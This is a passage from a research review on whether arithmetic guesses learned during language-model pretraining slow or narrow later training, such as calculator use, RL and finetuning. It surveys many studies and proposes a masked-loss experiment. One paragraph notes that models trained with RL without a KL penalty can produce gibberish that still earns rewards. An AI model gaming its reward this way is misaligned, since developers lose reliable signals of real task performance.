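In these cases the models adopted the tool's false numbers even though their own answers were correct, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models generally prefer their own answers to a tool's. They adopted the same false numbers much less often when the researchers presented them as information from the user. The models had apparently learned to give tool output special weight, which would make an old guess harmless as long as the calculator is right.

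The two studies used different tasks. Yang and colleagues mostly used single operations, where the tool's output is the whole answer. In Xu and colleagues' problems, code often supplies one part of a longer argument, and the model has to fit the result into reasoning that may already conflict with it. A model could accept a calculator's output for 324 × 87332 and still override one halfway through a geometry problem.

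Models also call tools they don't need. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) sorted school mathematics problems into easy and hard by whether a model usually solved them without tools. On the easy problems, models still averaged 0.93 tool calls per problem, and access to tools mostly lowered their accuracy. For GPT-5.2 it fell from 99% to 95%, and for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B from 89% to 39%. Some of the smaller drops may be chance, because a model that does well on a problem in one round of testing will tend to do slightly worse in the next. On the hard problems, tools raised the average accuracy of the leading models from 16% to 46%.

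Late training is part of the cause, because RL can make a model rely on tools too much even though it had none during pretraining. When RL rewarded only correct final answers, tool calls grew by 65% during training. A reward that also accounted for efficiency cut calls by more than 60% without lowering accuracy.

Zeng and colleagues did find one pattern that fits step 3. Some models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3, often didn't call a tool on problems they almost never solved without one. The researchers think these models wrongly treat such problems as already solved. A plausible guess could do harm in this way without competing with a calculator's result, because the model would answer before calling the calculator.

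## Whether earlier learning slows or narrows later learning

A guess that survives later training matters only if it does harm. In step 4 of their argument, Dietz and Klakow name two harms, slower training and poorer generalisation. To tell them apart, a researcher has to measure both how fast a model improves during the later training and how well it generalises at the end.

### Bare answers before reinforcement learning

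A month after the IGC paper, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) made a similar argument about reasoning in *Position*. They hypothesise that pretraining on text leaves a model in a "local minimum" from which later RL cannot easily free it. Like Ruan and colleagues, they note that most text leaves out the reasoning behind its results. They want developers to use RL from the start to train models to reason.

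Training a language model from scratch with RL is still very hard, so the researchers tested a smaller version of the idea. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already pretrained on text and finetuned to follow instructions. They asked it which of four vectors was orthogonal to a given one. Two vectors are orthogonal if the products of their matching entries add to zero. For [−2, −1, 0], one of the options was [0, 0, 2], which is correct because all three products are zero. Another was [−1, 1, 5], which is wrong because 2 − 1 + 0 = 1.

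One copy of the model had only RL, for 31 steps. Another had the same RL after SFT, with 100 passes over 100 questions and their bare answers.

| Model | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88% | 89% |
| RL only | 94% | 93% |
| SFT only | 100% | 82% |
| SFT, then RL | 100% | 80% |

The finetuned copy answered immediately, although it was prompted to think step by step, and RL did not restore the steps. Han and colleagues conclude that training on answers without reasoning steps limits what a model can discover later.

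The lower test score is evidence of poorer generalisation but not of slower training, because the comparison covers only the two copies' final scores after the same number of RL steps. With 100 test questions, chance alone typically shifts a score in this range by three or four points. RL's four-point gain over the original model could be luck, but the 13-point gap between the two trained copies probably isn't.

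SFT had already lowered the test score to 82% before RL began, and RL changed it by only two questions. RL also provided very little training signal. The algorithm that Han and colleagues used samples several answers to each question and compares the reward for each with the average reward for the others. If the model gets every training question right, all the rewards are the same and provide no gradient. The habit of answering immediately may have survived because almost nothing in the training penalized it. Questions that the finetuned copy often got wrong would have been a better test of whether RL could break the habit.

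The habit came from 100 passes over 100 questions, not from pretraining. That is enough training to memorise the questions, and overfitting may likewise explain the IGC hybrids. The copy that generalised better had been through the same pretraining on text and could already solve 89% of the test questions before Han and colleagues trained it, so in this experiment pretraining supplied the correct procedure. They chose the task partly because this model sometimes reasoned correctly without help, which gave RL something to reward.

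Smaller amounts of SFT can have a similar effect. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained models to navigate between screens with one to five passes of SFT, then RL. The model with one pass started RL with lower rewards than the others but learned faster and ended with the highest rewards.

Other results conflict on whether SFT harms RL. According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), some studies find that SFT helps weak base models and can harm strong ones. One study found that software bugs explained some of the reported advantages of other methods, and that SFT followed by RL did best once the bugs were fixed.

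### Go with and without human games

Han and colleagues take their main analogy from the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to imitate human games and then improved through reinforcement learning. Its successor, AlphaZero, started from random weights, learned only by playing against itself, and became stronger than AlphaGo. But DeepMind also changed the network and other parts of the system, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning from human games.

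To isolate the effect of pretraining, Han and colleagues trained two agents on a small 9×9 board. One learned to predict the moves in 80,824 games between strong human players, then played about 20 million games against itself. The other learned from self-play alone. They also added a penalty that kept the pretrained agent close to what it had learned from the human games, as developers often do when they apply RL to language models. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the agent's probabilities have moved from their pretrained values.

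The self-taught agent won 66% of its games against the pretrained one with a penalty weight of 0.1 and 92% with a weight of 0.5.

A penalty like this can preserve a bad guess even if training works perfectly. For a single decision, the best compromise between a reward r and a KL penalty with weight β has a known solution:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β).

Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the pretrained agent gives the only winning move a probability of 1%. With β = 0.5, the best compromise multiplies the odds of that move by e⁴, or about 55, which raises its probability to only 36%. With β = 0.1, the factor is e²⁰, and the agent would play the winning move almost every time. These numbers are only an illustration, since a real game has many decisions, but a strict penalty can make an agent keep its old guesses however long it trains.

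Han and colleagues acknowledge that, without the penalty and with unlimited training, both agents could eventually play equally well, but they argue that language models generally need the penalty because without it they start producing gibberish that still earns rewards. If so, late RL may be limited in practice, but by a setting that developers can change. The risk of rewarding gibberish also seems smaller in arithmetic, where a program can check the exact answer. Like the test with vectors, the win rates compare only finished agents, so they don't measure how quickly either one learned.

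In language models trained to play Go, by contrast, learning from examples before RL raised the limit on what RL could achieve. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) applied RL to several general models with 7 or 32 billion parameters without first finetuning them on Go. These models got better at predicting moves but levelled off well below models that had been finetuned first, and none reached the 67% accuracy that the paper counts as beginner level.

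### More pretraining on human chess moves

Varying the amount of pretraining is a fairer test than leaving it out. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then used SFT to teach them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they used RL on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if every move in its solution was right.

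The pretraining stage resembles the situation in step 1. A player may think several turns ahead, but the record contains only the move, so a model that can't search ahead learns which moves are plausible. The later stages add a better procedure. If guessing plausible moves interferes with learning that procedure, more pretraining on human moves should make RL slower or less successful.

Shen and colleagues measured these two effects separately. They described each model's progress during RL as

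R = R₀ + B × log₁₀(C/C₀).

Here R is the share of test puzzles that the model solves on a single attempt, C is the computing power used for RL, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. R₀ is the value of R at C₀, and B is the gain in R from each tenfold increase in C. Poorer performance after RL would lower R₀, and slower learning would lower B.

More pretraining raised both. Models that predicted human moves better solved more puzzles after RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 depending on the amount of RL. B also rose with the amount of pretraining text (correlation 0.84). The test puzzles contained no positions from the training data, so the gain didn't come only from memorising positions. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model. They pretrained it on 10 to 200 billion tokens of text, mostly about mathematics, before SFT and RL on mathematics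 problems.

This is strong evidence against a large overall slowdown, at least at these sizes. Bad guesses could still slow RL by a smaller amount without the experiment showing it, because more pretraining also teaches a model useful things, such as the rules, the position of the pieces and the opponent's likely replies. If bad guesses made RL 5% slower and everything else made it 20% faster, the experiment would show only the net improvement.

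Shen and colleagues found that RL made some wrong guesses worse. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also sometimes strengthened a wrong favourite while the correct move stayed outside the top three. Both outcomes became more common as the puzzles got harder. In the larger models, RL improved the score for single attempts but barely changed the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts, so it did little to extend the range of puzzles they could solve. The models had these wrong favourites after SFT, so some may not have come from the human games.

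### How pretraining helps with addition

Pretraining can make arithmetic easier to learn. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) describes training versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on short sums such as "Put together 15 and 93". A pretrained GPT-2-XL reached 99.74% accuracy on new sums, while the same network trained from random weights reached 94.44%.

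The researchers traced the difference to the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the network. After pretraining, the embeddings for numbers contain Fourier features, waves that repeat along the number line. Their main periods are 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, similar to those of the circles in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix. The network that started from random weights developed no such waves. It could estimate the size of a sum but was often off by one.

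The effect was much larger in GPT-2-small. Trained from scratch, the model reached 53.95%. With the pretrained embeddings held fixed and all other weights started at random, it learned much faster and generalised better, reaching 100% in each of five runs.

The accurate method also relies on a rough estimate, as it does in Claude. Removing the long waves, which carry the answer's approximate size, from the layers of the finetuned GPT-2-XL lowered its accuracy to 6%. Removing the short waves lowered it to 27%.

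The version of GPT-2-small with pretrained embeddings is also useful for testing step 4, because its embeddings contain information about numbers but its later layers have none of the guessing rules that pretraining builds there. It could be compared with a fully pretrained GPT-2-small trained on the same sums. If the fully pretrained model learned more slowly, something in its other weights would be slowing the learning. The sums in this study are short, though, and the result might differ for long multiplications, where guesses are more often wrong.

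Pretraining can help even if the text contains almost no arithmetic. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) removed texts with mathematical symbols from a large collection of web pages, turned most numbers into words, and pretrained a model the size of GPT-2-small on the rest. They then taught it single-digit addition and subtraction without using zero as a number. It couldn't solve problems with zero at first, but it learned to with only about half as many examples as a model without pretraining needed. Some of the benefit of pretraining therefore doesn't come from arithmetic guesses, so comparing models with and without pretraining can't isolate the effect of those guesses.

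The researchers also pretrained a model of the same size on the unfiltered text, so the two models differed in their exposure to written numbers. This is close to the pair needed to test step 4. However, the model trained on unfiltered text had to switch to a different way of splitting numbers into tokens when its arithmetic training began, which may have limited how much it gained from having seen numbers.

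### Loss of plasticity

A model can also learn badly because it has lost plasticity, meaning that long training has made it worse at learning new things in general. If the problem is instead interference from particular heuristics, such as bad multiplication habits, the model should have trouble learning to use a calculator but not learning to write Danish, and switching off the neurons behind those habits should help. A model that has lost plasticity should have trouble with both tasks, and switching off those neurons should make little difference.

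In 2020, Ash and Adams, in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, showed how earlier training can do harm even if nothing in it was wrong. They trained image classifiers on a random half of a dataset and then on the whole of it, which they call a warm start. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the whole dataset from random weights. These are the results for one kind of network, an 18-layer ResNet trained with the Adam optimiser:

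| Images | Accuracy after a warm start | Accuracy from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 74.4% | 78.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred kinds) | 35.0% | 41.4% |
| SVHN (photographs of digits) | 93.5% | 93.6% |

On CIFAR-10, warm-started networks fitted the training images as well as networks trained from scratch, and did so faster, but they were less accurate on new images. Ash and Adams could close this gap by changing the learning rate or the number of images per training step, but training then took about as long as starting from scratch. The warm-started networks that generalised well had also moved far from their earlier weights, as if they had forgotten the first stage.

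Both halves of the data came from the same source, so the first stage taught no rule that the second contradicted. At most, the networks had learned details of the first half that didn't hold for other images. A few passes over the first half were enough to impair later learning somewhat.

Ash and Adams's remedy also counts against the idea that the old answers themselves were the problem. Before the second stage, they multiplied every weight by a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.6, and added a little random noise. In a simple network, shrinking the weights leaves its preferred answers unchanged and only makes it less confident. Networks treated this way matched the accuracy of networks trained from random weights, in less time. If arithmetic guesses behaved like this, developers could keep them and just shrink the weights and add noise before teaching the model to use a calculator.

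Whether a warm start helps depends partly on how much data the second task has. When Ash and Adams switched a model to a different dataset, earlier training often helped if the new dataset was small, but starting from random weights could be better if it was large. Developers usually post-train language models on far less data than they used for pretraining, so their situation is closer to the one where earlier training often helped.

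### Models with too much pretraining

Large amounts of pretraining can make language models harder to finetune. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) examined copies of OLMo-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. The base model improved throughout. But after the researchers finetuned the copies to follow instructions, the one pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on science questions. The 3-trillion-token copy was roughly as good as one pretrained on only 1.5 trillion. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining. A related model with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens.

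The cause seems to be that more pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. Springer and colleagues pretrained small models on different amounts of text and then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to the models with more pretraining. Adding noise doesn't train a model on a new method, so the damage can't come from an old guess interfering with one.

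They also worked out the effect in a simplified two-layer linear network, which learns its strongest features first. Learning another feature of strength σ changes the loss after noise by at least

2dγ²σ − σ²,

where d is the number of inputs and γ is the size of the noise. The σ² is what the network gains by learning the feature, and the first term is the extra damage that noise can then do. For features weaker than 2dγ², the damage is greater than the gain, so further pretraining makes the altered network worse.

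Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that the learning rate matters as well as the amount of text. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of pretraining, which lets the weights settle where small changes have larger effects. In SmolLM3-3B, whose developers kept the rate constant for most of pretraining, this sensitivity stayed flat until the rate fell and then rose sharply, as did the amount the model forgot during finetuning. The researchers consider the link convincing but say they can't prove that the lower rate was the cause.

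According to Rofin and colleagues, overtrained models learn new features and lose old ones more readily, which is almost the reverse of step 4. Such a model should lose its arithmetic guesses more easily, but it would also lose useful skills. Rofin and colleagues did not measure how well their models generalised on the finetuning task, so their results don't show whether changing features more readily leads to better learning.

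A less abrupt transition can reduce the damage. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) again tests copies of OLMo-1B from different stages of pretraining. The copies with more pretraining were damaged less when the researchers moved gradually from pretraining to instruction tuning, or mixed some pretraining text into the finetuning data, than when they switched abruptly. So at least part of the damage comes from how developers introduce the later training, and they can reduce it without moving that training into pretraining.

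True loss of plasticity may also affect language models, but perhaps only after very long training. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that models with more than 100 million parameters can become less efficient at learning from new text, even if the mixture of languages in their training data never changes. Larger models keep their plasticity for longer, but the researchers tentatively expect them to lose it too. As the models lost plasticity, more of their MLP neurons showed little activity, more of their attention heads stopped working properly, and their weights grew.

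If late training fails because the network has lost plasticity, adding a calculator early would help because the network can still learn new things easily at that stage, whether a calculator or anything else. Developers could also restore the network's plasticity before adding the calculator. Either remedy would work even if the model had never learned wrong answers.

### Does late training set a ceiling?

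Han and colleagues' hypothesis suggests a stronger version of step 4, in which guesses from pretraining limit what a model can achieve, no matter how long its developers train it afterwards. Dietz and Klakow don't go this far.

If pretraining on text sets a ceiling on later learning, it has to be above the level reasoning models have already reached. Three of them got perfect scores in the *Sketchpad* multiplication test, and reasoning models have also done well in mathematics that requires much more than calculation. The introduction to *Nothing from Something* mentions gold-medal results from OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and systems from two start-ups that solved 8 of the 12 problems on the Putnam exam, a contest for university students. By December 2026, AI systems had also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

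These successes don't rule out a ceiling, since a model that had learned correct methods from the beginning might do better still. They count against the strong version only if the models learned their methods late, which outsiders usually can't check. Companies have not published the details of most of the best mathematical models, as Zeng and colleagues point out in their work on zero. Some developers may have put worked reasoning into pretraining, which would make their models examples of early addition.

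More is known about how open theorem provers were trained. Zeng and colleagues attribute the progress of systems such as Goedel-Prover largely to growing amounts of training data, much of it synthetic, which models now help produce and check. Goedel-Prover-V2 learned most of its formal mathematics late, through finetuning, and its guesses from pretraining evidently didn't stop it from becoming a strong prover. But a prover can try many proofs and keep one that passes a computer check, so its success doesn't show how many bad guesses it makes or how much extra training they required.

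## A wrong habit or a missing skill

When researchers add the same skill early in one model's training and late in another's, the early model often ends up better. Unlearning would explain this, but so would the simpler idea that the late model has had less practice or has nothing to build on. To tell these explanations apart, it helps to know whether both models saw the same amount of the new material and whether the late model had a wrong habit that the early one never formed.

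### Early reasoning data, and more of it

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, pretrained four models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. The baseline was trained only on general text, including some mathematics and code. For the other three, a fifth of the tokens came from reasoning problems with written solutions. One was trained on 1.2 million selected problems whose solutions averaged more than 10,000 tokens, another on a much larger and more varied collection with mostly short solutions, and the third on both. All four models then went through supervised fine-tuning on 4.8 million reasoning examples.

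These are their average scores when the SFT data came from the collection with long solutions:

| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.70 | 29.92 |
| None, with twice as much SFT data | 52.70 | 34.01 |
| Long solutions | 54.98 | 37.33 |
| Varied, mostly short solutions | 64.09 | 46.70 |
| Both | 64.07 | 50.95 |

The scores fall after SFT because the second set of tests is harder. Even with twice the SFT data, the baseline scored 3.32 points below the weakest model trained on early reasoning data and almost 17 below the strongest. Akter and colleagues conclude that SFT can't make up for what pretraining left out.

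But the two models trained on very different amounts of reasoning data. For the model with long solutions in pretraining, those solutions made up a fifth of a trillion tokens, or 200 billion. At 10,000 tokens per solution, its 4.8 million SFT examples added about 48 billion, while the baseline's doubled SFT came to about 96 billion. The first model therefore trained on roughly two and a half times as much reasoning text, and it scored 3.32 points higher. About three quarters of that gap comes from a single coding test, on which it scored 24.76 and the baseline 14.60. In science, the baseline was slightly ahead.

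Akter and colleagues also applied RL to the baseline with ordinary SFT and to the strongest model. On eight tests, the two averaged 36.1 and 56.9 before RL and 37.92 and 56.66 after it. The paper describes the gap as still growing, but by its own figures RL narrowed it slightly, from 20.8 points to 18.7. The baseline remained far behind, but it gained about 1.8 points while the strongest model lost about 0.2. If old habits were holding the baseline back, one might expect it to have gained less than the other model.

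The baseline also may not have had more to unlearn than the other three models. They too trained on 800 billion tokens of general text containing the same kinds of bare results, so they had nearly as much opportunity to learn guesses. Worked solutions might steer a model away from guessing before the habit forms, but testing that would require looking for the guesses inside the models, and this study only measured their scores.

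In one comparison, models did seem to learn a worse way of answering from late training. Akter and colleagues took the models that had been given reasoning data early and finetuned them on the varied collection, whose solutions average only about 550 tokens. These models averaged 32.28 in mathematics, while the baseline reached 42.79 after SFT on long solutions. As in Han and colleagues' experiment with bare answers, the harm came from examples added after pretraining.

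### Mixing in the new data near the end of pretraining

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) moved the reasoning data by a smaller amount in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*. They trained models with 124 million parameters on puzzles about who lives on which floor of a tower. A typical clue is that Zoe lives three floors above Ella, but some clues identify a person indirectly, such as the best friend of whoever lives on floor 19. They used a program to generate 510 million tokens of step-by-step solutions.

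After pretraining, some models trained on these solutions for one, two or four passes and then had RL. For others, the researchers mixed the solutions into the last part of pretraining and, in most cases, into RL. RL introduced combinations of clues that the solutions had not covered. The best mixed models ended up more accurate than the best model trained in separate stages, even on puzzles larger than any in their training. Before RL, that model had been more accurate than the mixed ones on puzzles of the usual size.

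This comparison wasn't equal either. The models had the same number of RL steps but differed in total compute and in exposure to the solutions. Song and colleagues also picked the best of about 30 mixtures but the best of only six staged versions, which gave mixing more chances to do well. When they compared models at equal compute, staged training gave the highest accuracy at medium budgets, and mixing gave the highest at the largest budgets.

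The researchers began mixing in solutions only after 30,000 of about 38,000 pretraining steps. By then the models had been through almost 80% of the general text, so any guesses learned from it were probably in place, and mixing is unlikely to help by preventing them. Mixing more plausibly helps by reducing forgetting. The mixed models kept their general abilities about as well as a model with no puzzle training, whereas every staged model lost some of them.

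### Equal amounts of new data

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison in Part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models the size of GPT-2-small on computer-generated school mathematics problems. A problem might ask for the number of backpacks in a school, which the model can only calculate after working out the number of film studios and the number of backpacks in each. All calculations are modulo 23, which keeps the arithmetic easy. The hard part is finding an order in which each step can be done, and the most common mistake is to start calculating a quantity before the values it depends on are known.

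Ye and colleagues trained some models only on correct solutions, and others on solutions with a 20% chance, before each step, of a false start followed by a marker retracting it. They wanted to know whether a model pretrained only on correct solutions could later learn to correct itself in this way.

They tried two kinds of finetuning. Full finetuning changes all of a model's weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes them and trains small additions to some of the weight matrices. The figures are averages over many sets of problems, including some that need more steps than any in training:

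| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 91.8% |
| Correct solutions, then LoRA on solutions with corrections | 85.2–92.9% |
| Correct solutions, then full finetuning on solutions with corrections | 96.9% |
| Solutions with corrections from the start | 96.2% |

LoRA finetuning hardly helped and often did harm, although it used at least half as many tokens as pretraining. Full finetuning worked, but it used as many tokens as pretraining, so Ye and colleagues regard it as continued pretraining. They recommend teaching error correction during pretraining.

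Their figures don't show that earlier training got in the way. The last two models in the table saw the same number of tokens with corrections. One of them had first trained for just as long on text without corrections, and it still scored slightly higher. On the hardest problems, which were all longer than those in training, it was ahead in three of the four test sets, so the earlier training did not make it generalise worse.

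That model had twice as much training in total, which may have hidden a small disadvantage of starting without corrections. To check, Ye and colleagues trained a model for twice as long on solutions with corrections. Its accuracy was not significantly different from that of the model that learned correction late. A model could therefore spend the first half of its training without corrections and reach about the same accuracy.

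These are final scores, so they don't show whether the late model learned more slowly. In a later part of the series, Allen-Zhu, who also worked on this study, writes that full finetuning fails unless it lasts about as long as pretraining. But Part 2.2 lists full finetuning at only that length, so a shorter run might have been enough.

LoRA's failure looks more like a missing skill than a bad habit. With a tiny change to the model trained on correct solutions, the researchers could tell from its activations, with 99% accuracy, whether it was ready to calculate a given quantity. But when they used this signal to make the model try again after a mistake, accuracy on some of the hardest problems rose only from 78% to about 80%. Training on corrections from the start raised it to 92%. The model had most of what it needed to notice a mistake but lacked the skill to find a better step. LoRA may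 be too limited to add that skill, because in this experiment it changed only the embeddings and parts of the attention mechanism, leaving the MLPs frozen.

### Better at first, or better later

Adding data late can even work better at first than adding it early. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, then trained them on texts about music. They fixed the total amount of music text, which each model saw once, and varied how much of it came during pretraining. Finally, they finetuned every model on chemistry.

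Just after the music stage, the best model was the one that had seen all its music text late. After the chemistry stage, which made the models forget some of what they had learned about music, the best one had seen part of its music text early. When each model instead trained on music until it stopped improving, all of them reached nearly the same loss, whether or not they had seen music in pretraining, but the models with early exposure still forgot less afterwards.

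Right after training, the models trained on music only late did better than those exposed to it early when the data were limited, and about equally well when they weren't. They should have done worse if earlier training on web text had made music harder to learn. Early exposure instead helped the models retain the new knowledge. This could matter for calculator use too, since developers often continue to train a model after teaching it to use a tool, but it is a different benefit from the one that Dietz and Klakow propose.

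Song and colleagues found something similar with a larger model (0.76 billion parameters). They trained several versions with RL on mathematics, and for some they mixed general training text into the RL data. The versions with added text were at first less accurate at coding than the version without it, but all of them overtook it after identical RL on coding. Testing a model immediately after one stage of training can therefore mislead us about how well it will learn in the next.

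### How a missing skill can cause interference

Feng and colleagues explain their result with a simple theory, in which interference happens because something is missing. Like Springer and colleagues, they study a two-layer linear network. Such a network can represent a feature by multiplying two weights, u and v, so the feature's strength is uv. If the correct strength is β, the error is

½(uv − β)².

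The gradient for u is (uv − β)v, and the gradient for v is (uv − β)u. If both weights are zero, both gradients are zero, and training can never create the feature. A network that finishes pretraining without the features for a new task must therefore rely on the ones it has. Changing those features improves performance on the new task but harms older tasks that share them, and later training on something else can easily reverse the changes.

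Mixing a little data from the new task into pretraining can prevent this. If that data makes up a fraction α of the pretraining data, a new feature of strength β has an effective strength of αβ during pretraining. Suppose pretraining picks up every feature stronger than 0.5, and the new feature has a strength of 20. If 3% of the pretraining data comes from the new task, the feature's effective strength is 0.6, so the network learns it during pretraining. The network then has a separate feature for the new task and depends less on shared ones.

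In this theory, late training does harm because the model lacks a feature, not because it has to unlearn a wrong rule. To an observer, this could still look like interference between an old method and a new one.

The problem is less permanent than the theory implies. Weights in a real network are rarely exactly zero, so a missing feature should still develop, though slowly. The theory also implies that early exposure should lower the loss immediately after training on the new task, but in the experiment the losses with and without it were almost the same by the end of that training. The theory fits the later forgetting better, and it also fits the finding that the model lost less general ability while learning the new material when some of that material had appeared in pretraining.

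Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) gives an example of a skill that pretraining can leave out. It covers 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, pretrained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text. In one test, the model reads the birth years of three people and, for each of three other people, which of the first three was born in the same year. It then has to complete a sentence with the birth year of one of the other people, without writing any steps first.

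Guessing at random among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time, and most models stayed within 5 points of that. The 8-billion-parameter Transformers reached about 50%, but lost most of this lead when the test included 500 tokens of unrelated text. In a simpler test that stated the answer directly, every model scored at least 99.1% without unrelated text. The models could look up a birth year but could rarely combine two facts before answering.

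Allen-Zhu advises developers to add examples of such reasoning to pretraining well before the first trillion tokens, though harder material, such as competition mathematics, can wait. The aim is for the model's internal representations to form in a way that supports this reasoning while it is still acquiring knowledge, so that later training doesn't have to reshape them.

The 64 runs don't test this advice, because they all used the same text. The main support comes from earlier parts of the series, including the experiments with corrections. Allen-Zhu also describes adding such skills late as "costly, though not impossible". The models' answers resemble the guesses in Dietz and Klakow's argument, but nobody removed the guesses to see whether the models would learn the skill faster. A chain of thought might also make the missing skill less important, because the model can first find the right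 person and then look up that person's birth year.

### Comparing models with and without the guesses

One way to produce two models that differ only in their guesses is to pretrain both on the same text but mask the results of calculations in the loss for one of them. The digits would stay in the text, so in a sentence stating that 324 times 87332 is 28295568, the masked model could still use the product to predict the words that follow. But it would not be trained to predict the product itself, so it would probably learn little about which digits are likely.

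Masking the numbers, unlike deleting them, keeps the model familiar with them. The researcher should mask only results that the text states without showing the working, and leave simple facts such as 6 × 9 = 54 alone, because both models will need those elsewhere. Before continuing, it would be worth checking that the masking worked. A model that assigns equal probability to all ten digits has a loss of 18.4 nats on an eight-digit product. If the masking worked, only the unmasked model should have a loss clearly below that.

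Next, the researcher would add the same calculator to both models and train them on the same examples. All the weights should be trainable, unlike in the IGC experiment, where the frozen Llama could not unlearn anything. The researcher would then measure how many training steps each model needs to reach a chosen accuracy on new problems, and how accurate it is at the end of training, including on numbers longer than those in the calculator training.

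| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The unmasked model needs more steps | It has to unlearn or suppress its guesses |
| The unmasked model ends up less accurate on new problems | The guesses harm generalisation |
| The two models do equally well | The guesses are harmless, and early addition helps for other reasons, if at all |
| The masked model needs more steps | Learning to predict results was useful preparation |

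The last result would be hard to interpret on its own, because the masked model has had less practice at writing numbers. This could slow it down enough to hide real harm from guessing in the other model. A third model, trained on text in which random digits replace each result, could help. It would get the same practice at writing numbers of the right length but learn almost nothing about which digits are likely.

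The researcher could test for a missing skill at the same time. To use a calculator, a model has to copy numbers accurately, so half of the models of each kind could practise copying numbers during pretraining. If a missing skill is the main obstacle, this practice should speed up later learning whether or not the model has guesses. If the guesses are the main obstacle, masking should help even the models that can already copy well. Both could also be obstacles, and the researcher could use this design to measure how much each contributes.

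The model's wrong answers could also help distinguish a wrong habit from a missing skill. The researcher could record the unmasked model's answer to each test problem before adding the calculator. If its later mistakes often repeat those answers, even when the calculator returns the correct number, the old guesses still sometimes override the calculator. If the mistakes are mostly miscopied digits, the model hasn't learned to use the calculator properly.

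Ye and colleagues used a related form of masking in some of their runs, where the loss ignored the false starts so that the model never had to predict a mistake. This made almost no difference to accuracy. With false starts at a rate of 20%, the models averaged 96.2% without masking and 96.3% with it, and at a rate of 50% they averaged 97.5% and 97.7%. At the higher rate, models trained without masking did pick up a habit of making false starts. They took back two to four steps per problem on the harder tests, and masking reduced this number.

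This result is encouraging for a model that has learned to guess, but it covers an easier case. The training text corrected each mistake immediately, so the models learned the mistakes and the remedy together. In Dietz and Klakow's argument, the remedy comes only after pretraining.

Akter, Ye, Feng, Song and their colleagues did not run the masked comparison. It could be done with little compute. Allen-Zhu estimates that training 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 5,200 hours on an H200, a graphics processor for AI training. At that rate, pretraining a model the size of Feng and colleagues' smaller ones would take about seven hours on one processor, although small models usually run less efficiently. A model that small might learn few useful guesses from ordinary web text, so the researcher would probably have to add many stated products to give the unmasked model something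 to unlearn.

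## Giving the model correct results during pretraining

Developers could give a model correct results, or the steps that lead to them, during pretraining without first running the masked comparison to find out whether guesses do harm. Dietz and Klakow proposed one way to do this but didn't try it. Other researchers have tried related methods with program code, school arithmetic and facts about people.

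### A calculator that runs on all text

The calculator module needs labels to learn which numbers to read, and ordinary text has none. Dietz and Klakow would therefore mix a small amount of labelled arithmetic into the usual pretraining text. The calculator would run on all of the text, but the Input Mapping, which reads the numbers, would receive gradients only from the labelled examples, so errors in unlabelled text couldn't train it to misread numbers.

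If this worked, the model would no longer have to guess the product in the sentence "324 times 87332 is 28295568". The calculator would supply the digits, so the model would gain little from learning which digits are likely.

Word problems are harder to label automatically. Dietz and Klakow suggest letting a language model mark the places where a calculation might help, and keeping a label only if the result makes the text easier to predict. A model at the start of pretraining can't do this, so an already trained model would have to supply the labels.

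They concede that developers could use the same mixture to pretrain a model that calls an external calculator, but they expect this to work less well than their module. The model has to write each call as tokens, which lengthens the text and may distract the model from the passage it is predicting. They also argue that later tokens can't repair a mistake in an earlier one, because training corrects each token separately. Their module writes no tokens and runs once per calculation, and its gates can stay closed if a label is wrong.

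But the extra tokens would affect only texts that contain calculations, while the module would run on every text. A written call also leaves the calculator's inputs in the text, where they are available to the model and to anyone reading its output.

The proposal doesn't specify when the module should run. In the finetuning experiment, it ran at the end of the user's turn, but a web page has no turns and may contain dozens of calculations. The module would have to run at many positions, sometimes before both numbers have appeared in the text, a situation Dietz and Klakow designed it to avoid.

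Another difficulty is that the Input Mapping can't read numbers at the start of pretraining, so the calculator's results on unlabelled text would mostly be wrong. The model might learn to close the gates and guess, which is the habit the proposal is meant to prevent. Training on the labelled examples first might avoid this.

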